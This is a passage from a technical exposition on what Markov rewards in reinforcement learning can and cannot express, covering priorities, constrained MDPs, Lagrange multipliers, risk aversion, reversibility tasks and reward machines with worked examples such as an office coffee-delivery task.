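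The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups in 1955. Each member of the group has a utility function, and so does the group. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replace people with rewards and outcomes with runs. Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them, whereas an environment can have infinitely many runs and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over those runs, so Skalse and Abate's theorem does not simply follow from his. The four rules in the table respect the indifference condition, but they break axioms of expected utility theory and so do not correspond to maximising any group utility.

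Strict priority shows how the failure happens. Suppose sweeping the office matters strictly more to Alice than sweeping the kitchen. A reward of 3 for sweeping either room gives the cleaning robot's four deterministic policies the values 6, 4, 2 and 0, which is the order she wants. But a robot that sweeps the office nine times out of ten and always sweeps the kitchen has the value 3 × (0.9 × 4/3 + 2/3) = 5.6. It ranks above a robot that always sweeps the office and never the kitchen, whose value is 4, although under strict priority it should rank below. Raising the reward for the office to 1,000 does not solve the problem, because a robot that neglects the office once in a million visits and always sweeps the kitchen still ranks above one that always sweeps the office and never the kitchen.

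The general proof uses the result on reward hacking by Skalse, Howe and colleagues. A reward that expresses strict priority never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the most important reward. By that result, the two rewards rank all policies identically, including ties, so the less important rewards cannot break those ties.

This failure is less serious in a finite environment, where a large enough weight on the most important reward ranks all the deterministic policies correctly and makes the right policy optimal. The weight can still misrank randomised policies that sacrifice a tiny amount of the top priority. The designer must also know how large the weight needs to be, which depends on how close the policies' values can be.

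A Markov reward also cannot express an objective that ranks policies by how many of k thresholds they meet, but for a different reason. Such an objective has at most k + 1 ranks. If a Markov reward gives two policies different values, other policies take every value in between, so there are infinitely many ranks.

The best-worst-case objective, which maximises the lower of two expected rewards, may require randomisation but does not require memory. Suppose an agent can collect one unit of either reward at each step. Skalse and Abate's intuition is that the better choice may depend on how much of each the agent already has, whereas a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past. But an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step collects equal expected amounts without remembering anything. More generally, Szepesvári (2020) shows in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the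 reward hypothesis* that for every history-dependent policy there is a stationary one, possibly randomised, with the same occupancy measure. A Markov reward fails to express the objective because it cannot make the coin toss better than both of the choices it mixes. Memory becomes useful if the designer cares about the lower of the two totals within each run, since a series of coin tosses can produce more of one reward than the other.

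Two entries in the table's last column differ from the paper's. For the best worst case, the table includes rewards that rank policies the same way, which the paper omits. For example, if the second reward is twice the first and values can be positive or negative, neither reward always gives the lower value, but the first reward alone still orders the policies correctly. For the floor, the table excludes the case where the best policies only just reach it, which the paper includes, because the main reward may still have to break ties among those policies.

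Specialised algorithms can pursue these objectives directly. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 algorithm for strict priority by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, and they sketch a method for any rule that is a smooth function of the k values. The agent estimates how changing its policy would affect the function's value, then adjusts the policy to increase that value. A rule that isn't smooth, such as maximising the lowest of the k values, must first be approximated by one that is.

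Several newer algorithms handle priorities among objectives. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adjusts a policy by gradient steps while respecting a strict order of objectives. It avoids older methods on the grounds that weighted sums need extensive tuning and that searching a dense sample of the best trade-offs takes too much computation as the number of objectives grows. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) finds the actions in each state that are optimal or nearly optimal for the first objective, then uses the second objective to choose only among those. If an objective concerns the worst single cost of a run, the state must also record the worst cost so far.

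The same mathematics applies to fairness between people or groups, with one reward for each party. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, maximise the worst-off party's return and other non-linear measures of welfare using a fixed set of recorded data. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, find that randomised and history-dependent policies can be fairer than deterministic stationary ones. One of their methods includes each party's rewards so far in the state.

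### A limit on expected harm

For decades, researchers have studied problems with a floor on one reward as *constrained Markov decision processes*. In these, the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within limits. For example, a network controller may have to maximise throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target.

For example, a robot might make a single trip by either a fast route or a slow one. The fast route has speed 1 and expected harm 1, and the slow route has 0 for both. Expected harm may not exceed 0.2. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected speed and expected harm both equal p, so the best permitted policy sets p = 0.2.

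A Markov reward that pays x for the fast route and y for the slow one gives this policy the value

J(p) = p·x + (1 − p)·y = y + p·(x − y),

which is a straight line in p. If x is larger than y, the best policy is p = 1, which causes five times the permitted harm. If x is smaller, the best policy is p = 0, which is needlessly slow. If they are equal, all policies tie. No pair of numbers puts the peak at 0.2.

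A designer may not want p = 0.2, because the robot then takes the harmful route on one trip in five rather than driving a little less dangerously on every trip. If the designer wants expected harm below 0.2 whichever route the robot picks, only the slow route qualifies, and a Markov reward can easily express that. The difficulty arises for limits on averages, such as an emissions budget or a permitted rate of dropped calls, where it makes sense to use the allowance on some occasions and not others.

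Limits on averages have another odd consequence, which Szepesvári illustrates with two states. An agent in the right state stays there and earns 1 under both the main reward and the constrained one. An agent in the left state can stay, for 0 under both, or cross to the right, for +1 under the main reward and −1 under the constrained one. Only the first step counts, and the expected constrained reward must be at least 0. An agent that is certain to start on the left is therefore not allowed to cross. If it starts there with probability 0.8, it should cross a quarter of the time, because the 0.2 it expects to earn from starting on the right offsets the 0.2 it expects to lose by crossing. With a probability of 0.5, it should always cross. So the best behaviour in the left state depends on where else the agent might have started, which never happens with an ordinary Markov reward.

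Constrained problems are not especially hard to solve if the agent may randomise. A linear program finds the best occupancy measure, which can be converted into a policy, and with n constraints some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. Szepesvári acknowledges that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomised decisions, because they are difficult to explain and account for. But if the policy must be deterministic, even checking whether one can meet the constraints is NP-hard.

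### What Lagrange multipliers achieve

The standard tool for constraints is the *Lagrange multiplier*, a price λ for each unit by which harm exceeds the limit. The agent then maximises

speed − λ·(harm − 0.2) = p − λ·(p − 0.2).

| Price λ | Best p | Highest attainable total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | any | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

For every value of the multiplier λ, the last column is an upper bound on the speed of permitted policies, because a policy that keeps harm within the limit receives either no penalty or a bonus. The lowest of these bounds is 0.2, at λ = 1, and it equals the best permitted speed. So λ = 1 is the rate at which speed and harm trade off at the optimum, and no permitted policy can exceed a speed of 0.2.

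Even the correct multiplier does not identify the policy that solves the constrained problem. It makes the penalty for the fast route equal to its reward of 1, so both routes are worth the same and all policies tie. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one the "scalarization fallacy". If the belief were true, every constrained problem would have a deterministic solution, because an ordinary reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. He compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays all three uniformly at random. Every strategy does equally well on average, but only playing the same way leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

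Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find the same problem in a patrol task. A robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The robot can do this by tossing a coin to choose each move. Now suppose it earns a reward of 1 for time at the base, and λ₁ and λ₂ for time in the two regions. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the robot maximizes its reward by spending half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If either is above 1, it stays in the more valuable region. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward.

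Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier after training and to treat it as part of the state. The agent learns a policy for every value of the multiplier, which rises whenever the agent falls behind on a requirement and drops whenever it gets ahead. For example, suppose the delivery robot makes its trip repeatedly. The multiplier starts at 0 and changes after each trip by half the difference between the harm and 0.2, so a fast trip adds 0.4 and a slow one subtracts 0.1. The robot takes the fast route whenever the multiplier is below 1. It begins with three fast trips, which bring the multiplier to 1.2, and three slow ones then lower it to 0.9. From then on, the robot repeats one fast trip followed by four slow ones, so average harm approaches 0.2.

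The penalty weight tracks how much harm the robot has caused relative to its allowance. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run averages of such a run meet every requirement with probability one and that the main reward comes close to the best possible. This guarantee covers only the run as a whole. The policy the robot is following at any given moment would violate the limit or waste the allowance if it continued forever, so one cannot stop adjusting the weight and keep the latest policy.

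A similar instability affects training. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should adapt much faster than the policy, and that most published algorithms with two speeds do the reverse. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, only the slower-adapting of the two settled down, so when the multiplier was slower, the policy kept swinging between extremes. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows such oscillations in a standard method on a problem with two actions and one constraint, much like the choice of routes. The usual guarantees cover a mixture of all the policies produced during training. Using the mixture means storing them all and picking one at random, and that policy may violate the constraint badly.

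Lu and colleagues instead add a small bonus for randomness, or *entropy*, which breaks the ties. In the route example, a suitable penalty slightly above 1 then makes p = 0.2 the unique best policy. The bonus depends on the agent's action probabilities, so it is not a Markov reward and the result does not contradict the theorem.

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, treat constraints as one case of a larger family of objectives that are convex functions of the occupancy measure. Despite the title, they prove that no fixed Markov reward can capture these objectives in general. They solve these problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. The first player needs only an algorithm for ordinary rewards. Szepesvári similarly concludes that constraints count against the reward hypothesis, but that methods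 for a single reward remain useful as a component.

One can also keep the reward function fixed and put everything that changes into the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds a running total of constraint violations to the state. At each step, the agent receives the original reward minus any increase in a penalty on this total, so its rewards over a run sum to the original rewards minus the penalty on the final total. This reward is Markov on the enlarged state, but the memory it needs grows with the length of the run. For 10,000 steps, the method distinguishes about four million levels of violation, so a small finite memory could at best approximate it.

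### Risk aversion

An agent that maximises expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, since the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Many people would take the 5. Economists usually model this preference by applying a concave function to the amount received, such as the square root, which rises more slowly as the amount grows. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24 and the gamble only half of √11, or 1.66.

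In reinforcement learning, the amount received is the return of a run, so the designer would want a second Markov reward whose return is the square root of the first one's. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists if the discount factor is at least 0.5, unless all runs have the same return. More generally, they prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, the return of one equals a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Such a transformation is called *affine*, and it does not change any choice between gambles. The theorem rules out the square root and the logarithm, as well as the exponential and quadratic utility functions that economists often use.

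The proof uses runs with equal returns. Take γ = 0.5 and three transitions with rewards 0, 4 and 10. A run that gets 4 at every step has a return of 8. So does a run that gets 10 at steps 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 and so on, counting from step 0, and 0 at all other steps, because the discounted weights of the steps with reward 10 add up to 0.8. A second reward function that ranks all runs the same way must also give these two runs equal returns, so its middle reward must lie 40% of the way from its lowest to its highest. The same argument fixes the relative position of every reward, so the second function is an affine copy of the first. The argument works when γ is at least 0.5, because weights chosen from 1, γ, γ², … can then add up to any number between 0 and their total.

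Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a condition on the discount factor. A counterexample with γ = 0.1 shows that it does. Rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 rank all runs in the same order as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, because the first step at which two runs differ outweighs all later steps combined, but neither return is an affine transformation of the other. This matters little at the discount factors used in practice.

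More intuitively, Markov rewards fail because a risk-averse agent may need to know what it has already earned. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the agent can reach the choice between 5 and the gamble with either 0 or 100 in hand. With 0, it should take the certain 5. With 100, it should gamble, because the certain option has utility √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble has expected utility (√111 + √100)/2 ≈ 10.27. If the state does not include the agent's earlier earnings, no Markov reward can make both choices uniquely optimal.

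The exception is a tree-shaped environment, in which exactly one path leads to each state until the run ends. The state then identifies the entire past, including all the reward the agent has received, so a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the return. If the agent faces the choice between 5 and the gamble only once, the environment is a tree, and the designer can give a reward of √5, √11 or 0 at the end. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because the designer must know the environment in detail and the reward may encourage different behaviour in other environments. Their theorem therefore compares all sequences of states and actions, including those that a given environment makes impossible. That standard is reasonable for a reward that has to work in many environments, though it is demanding when the designer has one known environment in mind.

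Most risk-averse algorithms supply the missing information by adding a running total of past rewards to the state, an approach that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced in 2011. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues call this total the *stock* and show that policies that depend only on the state and the stock can be optimal for many objectives, including many concave utilities and staying close to a target. For discounted problems, the objective must rank gambles the same way when all amounts are multiplied by the discount factor. Square-root utility meets this condition, but exponential utility does not. They also trained a single agent to aim for different final scores in the video game Pong, with the target set through its initial stock. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends the approach to other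 forms of discounting.

Safety researchers often use a different measure of risk, the *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Over the worst half, it is 5 for the certain 5 and 0 for the gamble. The gamble becomes preferable only when the worst cases include more than about 92% of the probability. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) turns this objective into a Markov reward on a state that includes the running total. The agent starts with a target and earns, at each step, the amount by which it reduces the remaining shortfall. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent received its reward only at the end, which makes it hard to learn which steps helped. The running total can take any value in a range, so Muni and colleagues round it to a grid and prove limits on the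 resulting error.

An agent that avoids risk may end up doing very little. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests an agent that collects two resources while avoiding enemies. With the most cautious of three settings, the agent was never defeated, but in 82% of runs it returned without the resource near the enemies, carrying either the other resource or nothing. Even with better algorithms, the designer still has to decide whether that is the right balance.

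### Being able to return

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. For example, an agent can follow the instruction "Always be able to return to the start" without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophical distinction between what is the case and what could or must be. It is a modal fact, for instance, that the Eiffel Tower could have been a colour other than brown.

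They define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. For example, an agent might earn 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot get back to the start. They prove that for each known environment, some Markov reward ranks all policies in the same way as the modal reward. But no single Markov reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

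Both parts are easy to prove. In a known environment, evaluating the modal reward with that environment's transition probabilities leaves a function of state and action. The impossibility holds by definition, since "vacuous" means that one Markov reward gives the right ordering in every environment. The substantive question is therefore whether the instructions people care about are vacuous, and a small example shows that an instruction about the ability to return is not vacuous.

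A robot starts in a hall and can enter a storeroom. Each step in the storeroom earns 1 if the robot could get back to the hall, and −1 otherwise. In one building the storeroom door stays open, and in another it locks behind the robot. One robot stays in the hall, while a second enters the storeroom and remains there without trying the door. The second robot does better than the first in the building with the open door and worse in the other. But each robot's run is the same in both buildings, so a reward that depends only on what happens gives it the same value in both and cannot reverse the ranking. This is also true of history-based rewards, so adding memory does not help.

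Skalse and Abate argue that a separate reward for each known environment is not good enough, because someone would have to list by hand all the states from which the start is reachable. This takes labour and detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. They add that a method which requires a model of the environment is arguably not reinforcement learning. These are not their best arguments, since a program with a model can find those states by working backwards from the start, and many reinforcement learning agents learn their own model.

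The stronger argument is that the environment may change. With a reward computed for the building with the open door, the robot would enter the storeroom of the other building and get stuck, although the original instruction was right for both. Skalse and Abate mention agents that train in a simulation and then work in the real world. An agent with a modal reward makes the same mistake if it evaluates that reward with the simulator's transition probabilities, so it has to keep learning what is possible in its actual surroundings. Their claim is therefore convincing for agents that move between environments or enter unknown ones. For a robot in a fixed and well-mapped workspace, a Markov reward computed in advance is enough.

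They also outline an algorithm for learning such tasks, though they did not implement it. Besides its main task, the agent learns how well it could perform certain other tasks, called *affordances*, if it tried. To preserve the ability to return, the affordance would be "reach the start", and the agent would multiply its main reward by a factor that is close to 1 where it could do this well and 0 where it could not do it. The agent must learn the affordance from experience gathered while doing other tasks, which methods such as Q-learning allow. The formula has a flaw if the main reward can be negative, because an agent penalized at every step would be attracted to states of no return, where the factor of 0 cancels the penalty.

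Existing methods for avoiding side effects already pursue some modal objectives, for instance by penalising an agent for making other states harder to reach. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates how likely an agent is to return to a state within K steps of taking an action, by keeping a running average of how often it does so. This is simple and needs no model, but it measures whether the agent *does* return under its current behaviour, so an action can look irreversible merely because the agent had no reason to go back.

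*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes two senses of being "able to return" when outcomes are uncertain. An action is weakly reversible if, whatever its outcome, some policy might lead back to the original state. It is strongly reversible if, whatever its outcome, some policy can end only in that state and never loses the possibility of reaching it. An action that leaves a drone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of flying home would be only weakly reversible.

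An agent in the physical world must also recognise from its cameras which situations it cannot recover from. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) found that in robotic manipulation, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, released in 2024, could barely do this when prompted directly. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal visual features was highly accurate, so those features contained the relevant information. But such classifiers did not work on structurally different kinds of task, because failure looks different in each.

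## Reward machines: rewards that depend on a finite memory

Algorithms for risk-averse and constrained objectives often add a running total to the state, which can take an unlimited number of values. Many tasks need far less memory. In the "exclusive or" task, Alice wants the agent to take different actions in two alternating states, so knowing the agent's last action is enough to tell whether the next one is right. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that stores this kind of information. It has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as events occur in the environment, and its current state determines which reward applies.

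### Origins in temporal logic

Rewarding behaviour that extends over time is an older idea than reward machines. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, noted that people often want such rewards, although the standard theory lets a reward depend only on the current state. Adding enough of the history to the state always solves this problem, but working out what to add by hand is difficult. They let the designer describe the behaviour in a temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, and attach a value to each description. Their algorithm then constructs an equivalent MDP with a Markov reward, which standard planning methods can solve.

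*Representing Rewards with PLTL* describes a logic of this kind, whose formulas describe the past and present. "Previously f" is true if f held one step ago, and "f since g" is true if g held at some point and f has held ever since. The designer pairs each formula with a number, and the reward at each step is the sum of the numbers whose formulas the history satisfies. Suppose the designer pairs 1 with "the agent is at the office, has been at the coffee machine, and has never broken a decoration". An agent that satisfies this formula and stays at the office would then receive 1 at every step. To reward only the delivery, the formula must also require that the agent has not already been at the office since it got the coffee.

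By the 2010s, researchers commonly translated a temporal-logic formula into a finite automaton and rewarded the agent when the automaton reached an accepting state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues then proposed writing the reward directly as an automaton. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they argued that there is little reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since someone has to program it anyway. They gave a cleaner definition in a longer paper, *Reward Machines* (2020; journal version 2022). A single reward machine can output several different rewards, while a task with several rewards may need several ordinary automata, because each one only accepts or rejects a sequence, as Hyde and Santos point out in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024).

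### The parts of a reward machine

The designer first chooses a set of *propositions*, high-level events such as "the agent has reached the office". Each is true or false at every step. The *labelling function* L(s, a, s′) takes a transition and returns its *label*, the set of propositions true after it. The labels of a run, in order, form its *trace*.

In the definition that Toro Icarte and colleagues now use, the machine itself has five parts:

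- a finite set of machine states;
- a start state u₀, which is one of them;
- a set of terminal states, which end the task and may be absent if the task never ends;
- a transition rule δ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and the label is σ;
- a reward rule, which assigns to each machine state u a Markov reward Rᵤ(s, a, s′).

Suppose the machine is in state u and the agent takes action a in environment state s, arriving in s′. The labelling function returns the label σ = L(s, a, s′). The agent receives the reward Rᵤ(s, a, s′), and the machine moves to δ(u, σ). The reward therefore depends on the machine's state before the latest event.

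In a *simple* reward machine, the reward depends only on the machine state and the label. Any simple machine can be rewritten as a full one by setting Rᵤ(s, a, s′) to the reward that the simple machine gives for u and L(s, a, s′). The full version is useful when the reward depends on details that the labels omit. In one experiment by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty at every step for applying large forces to its joints. A simple machine could not have computed the penalty, because the labels showed when the robot reached one of the points but not how much force it was applying.

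The 2018 definition had no terminal states and attached rewards to the machine's transitions instead of its states, but these differences are a matter of convenience. More importantly, its labels could depend only on the environment state that the agent had just entered. That state does not always show which action the agent took, so letting labels depend on the whole environment transition allows a machine to store information that it previously could not.

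Reward machines output fixed numbers, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) treats as a limitation. In its example, an agent collects gold or platinum and takes it to a marketplace. The machine stores which metal the agent has collected, so it can give a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. If the market price fluctuates at random, no ordinary reward machine can reproduce the rewards exactly. This is a problem for someone who wants to infer a machine from noisy data, but it does not limit which policy orderings a designer can express, because replacing each random reward with its average leaves every policy's expected return unchanged.

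### Fetching coffee without breaking anything

The standard example is an office laid out on a 12-by-9 grid. The agent moves one square at a time in any of four directions. Some squares contain a coffee machine, the mail, the office where deliveries go, or a decoration that breaks if the agent steps on it. Four others are named A, B, C and D. Each of these eight kinds of square has a proposition that is true when the agent arrives on a square of that kind.

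The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. Its reward machine has two non-terminal states: u₀, in which the agent has no coffee, and u₁, in which it has some.

| Machine state | Label includes | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee) | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
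| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

Eight propositions allow 2⁸ = 256 different labels, so a table with a row for every label would need 512 rows. Six rows are enough because each condition is a logical formula that covers many labels.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a short successful run in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts at square (4, 6), with the coffee machine immediately to its left and the office two squares below.

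| Step | Move | New square | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 1 | right | (4, 6) | empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | down | (4, 5) | empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4, 4) | office | u₁ → end | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the agent instead walks straight down from its starting square, it reaches the office after two moves. The machine is still in u₀, so the agent earns nothing, though it can still go back for the coffee. In both runs the agent moves down from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but this transition earns 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, which is impossible with a Markov reward.

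Parac and colleagues also label the starting square, whereas Toro Icarte and colleagues label only transitions. Both conventions give the same result on this run because the starting square is empty. If the agent started at the coffee machine, it would have coffee immediately under the first convention, but under the second it would have to leave the square and come back.

Other tasks need machines of different shapes. To patrol A, B, C and D in order, a machine can use four states arranged in a loop, one for each place the agent must visit next. To deliver both coffee and mail, collected in either order, the machine needs four states to record whether the agent has nothing, only coffee, only mail, or both. Each further item that the agent may collect at any time doubles the number of states, so ten items require 1,024, which is still finite but impractical to draw by hand.

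### Treating the machine state as part of the state

A reward machine's reward depends on history only through the machine state. If we pair each environment state s with each machine state u, the pairs (s, u) are the states of an ordinary MDP, the *product* of the environment and the machine. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability

p′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

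and the reward for this transition is Rᵤ(s, a, s′). Once the machine reaches a terminal state, all further rewards are 0.

The product is an MDP. Its reward is Markov because it depends only on s, u, a and s′, which all belong to the latest step. Its transition probabilities depend only on the current pair and the action, because the old machine state and the latest transition determine the new machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy for the pairs has the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. Algorithms for ordinary MDPs therefore work without modification. Q-learning, for instance, estimates the value of each action for each pair (s, u) instead of each s.

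The product has far fewer states than a complete memory of the past would require. The office has 108 squares, so two machine states give 216 pairs, no matter how long the run lasts.

The agent does have to know the machine state. On the coffee route, it passes through square (4, 6) twice, first going left to get the coffee and then going down to deliver it. A deterministic policy that depended only on the agent's position would take the same action both times. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent does not need to store its whole history for this. If it has access to the labelling function, it can compute the label at each step and update the machine state itself.

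If the agent ignores the machine state, the rewards look inconsistent. Hyde and Santos define a *reward conflict* as two occurrences of the same transition with different rewards, such as the final step into the office with and without coffee. Q-learning would average the two, and the average would shift whenever the agent changed how often it fetched coffee first. Hyde and Santos use these conflicts to infer an unknown machine from recorded runs. Their method first searches for a two-state machine that separates all the conflicting transitions, then adds a state whenever no such machine exists.

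If the machine has just one state, the second half of each pair never changes and the product is the same as the original environment. The machine then amounts to a single Markov reward. Conversely, any Markov reward can be written as a reward machine with one state, so reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. (A *simple* machine with one state is more limited, because it must give the same reward to all transitions with the same label.)

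Abel and colleagues anticipated the objection that their impossibility results arise only because they require rewards to be Markov. They replied that history-based rewards raise the question of whether the state space must also change to keep the Markov property. A reward machine changes it in a limited and explicit way, by adding the machine's state u to the environment state s. The same reward is history-based if the state is s and Markov if the state is (s, u), so what Markov rewards can express depends partly on whether the designer may enlarge the state.

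Giving the agent access to the reward machine also speeds up learning, because the agent can use each real step to work out what reward it would have received in every other machine state.

### A machine for the "exclusive or" task

The acceptable policies in the "exclusive or" task are (1, 2) and (2, 1), which take different actions in A and B. No Markov reward makes both of them better than (1, 1) and (2, 2).

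A simple reward machine with three states does. It has a start state, two memory states that record the last action, and no terminal states. Its two propositions are "the agent took action 1" and "the agent took action 2".

| Machine state | If the agent takes action 1 | If the agent takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| start | reward 0, go to "last was 1" | reward 0, go to "last was 2" |
| last was 1 | reward 0, stay | reward 1, go to "last was 2" |
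| last was 2 | reward 1, go to "last was 1" | reward 0, stay |

Under either acceptable policy, the agent earns nothing at the first step, because there is no earlier action to compare with, and 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

Under (1, 1) and (2, 2), the agent never changes its action, so it earns 0. The acceptable policies are equally good, and no policy can earn more than 9, so the machine expresses the task even on the strict reading.

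The impossibility proof for Markov rewards showed that the two acceptable policies must have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones. Here the totals are 18 and 0. The proof began by writing each policy's value as

J(i, j) = 5 (R(A, i) + R(B, j)),

and this is the step that no longer holds. With the machine, taking action 2 in B earns 1 if the previous action was 1 and 0 if it was 2, so there is no single number R(B, 2) to factor out.

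In the product, the reward is Markov and factoring works again, but the terms no longer cancel. After the first step, the agent's location, last action and next action determine each transition in the product, so there are eight possible transitions, and each policy uses two of them.

| Policy (A, B) | In A | In B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | last was 2, takes 1 | last was 1, takes 2 | 9 |
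| (2, 1) | last was 1, takes 2 | last was 2, takes 1 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | last was 1, takes 1 | last was 1, takes 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | last was 2, takes 2 | last was 2, takes 2 | 0 |

No two policies share a transition after the first step. In the original environment, by contrast, (1, 2) shares its action in A with (1, 1) and its action in B with (2, 2), which is why raising its value also raised theirs. Each of the eight transitions has a discounted weight of 4.5 under the policy that uses it. If the reward may also depend on the agent's location, the designer can therefore give the four policies any values by choosing the eight rewards. The same three machine states are enough for every ordering of these policies, not just the one Alice wants.

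Randomised policies show what the machine adds in algebraic terms. Suppose the agent takes action 1 with probability p in A and with probability q in B. Under any Markov reward, the policy's value in this environment is a constant plus a multiple of p plus a multiple of q. With the machine, each step after the first earns 1 with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, so the value is

J = 9 (p + q − 2pq).

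The term pq makes the better action in B depend on what the agent does in A, and no Markov reward can produce this term. The formula also gives the agent that tosses a fair coin at every step a value of 4.5, well below that of the acceptable policies. Miura's vector rewards must accept this agent if they accept both (1, 2) and (2, 1).

Skalse and Abate's menu condition also shows why the machine works. No menus of permitted actions for A and B pick out Alice's two policies, but menus for pairs of environment state and machine state can. The agent may take either action at the start, only action 2 when its last action was 1, and only action 1 when its last action was 2.

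These menus also permit a behavior that was not on Alice's list. The agent could take action 1 first, whichever state it starts in, and alternate from then on. It would behave like (1, 2) in runs that start in A and like (2, 1) in runs that start in B, which no stationary policy for the original environment does. Alice has little reason to object, because the agent still takes different actions in the two states in every run.

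Small machines also work for the natural examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express. Suppose an agent must go round an obstacle in either direction without turning back. The labelling function can determine from the agent's position and move whether it is going clockwise or counterclockwise. The machine stores the last direction and gives a reward of 1 when the next move continues it. For "always move in the same direction" on a grid, a machine can store the last of four directions and reward the agent for repeating it. However, this second machine scores individual runs rather than whole policies. A policy that always goes left in the top row and right in the row below also earns the maximum, because an agent following it never changes direction within a run.

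### What the labels leave out

A reward machine changes state only in response to labels, so it can store only information that the labels contain. In the "exclusive or" task, suppose the labels included the agent's location but not its action. The agent alternates between A and B whatever it does, so for a given start all four policies produce the same trace. A simple reward machine would therefore give them the same return.

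A full machine would also fail, even though its reward functions can depend on the current action. At any given step, the machine state and the agent's location would be the same under all four policies. Each action would be taken by one acceptable policy and one unacceptable policy, so the two pairs would earn the same total reward at every step. The sum of the acceptable policies' values would therefore again equal the sum of the unacceptable policies' values. The 2018 definition, in which labels depend only on the new environment state, also cannot handle the task unless that state already records the last action. If it does, an ordinary Markov reward is enough.

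What a reward machine can express therefore depends on the propositions the designer has chosen. Parac and colleagues' definition of a task requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. Subramani and colleagues remove the restriction by letting the machine respond directly to transitions, which is equivalent to having a separate proposition for every combination of state, action and next state. This is the right choice for studying what finite memory can do in principle, because any failure must then come from the memory and not from the propositions.

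A coarse vocabulary makes a reward machine easier to reuse. The rules for the coffee task refer to coffee, the office and decorations but not to coordinates, so a designer can reuse them in a building with a different floor plan by replacing only the labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested ten tasks from a Minecraft-like game on ten randomly generated maps. One task was to collect wood and iron in either order and then use a factory to make a bridge. A Markov reward that depended on the agent's coordinates would have to be rewritten for each map.

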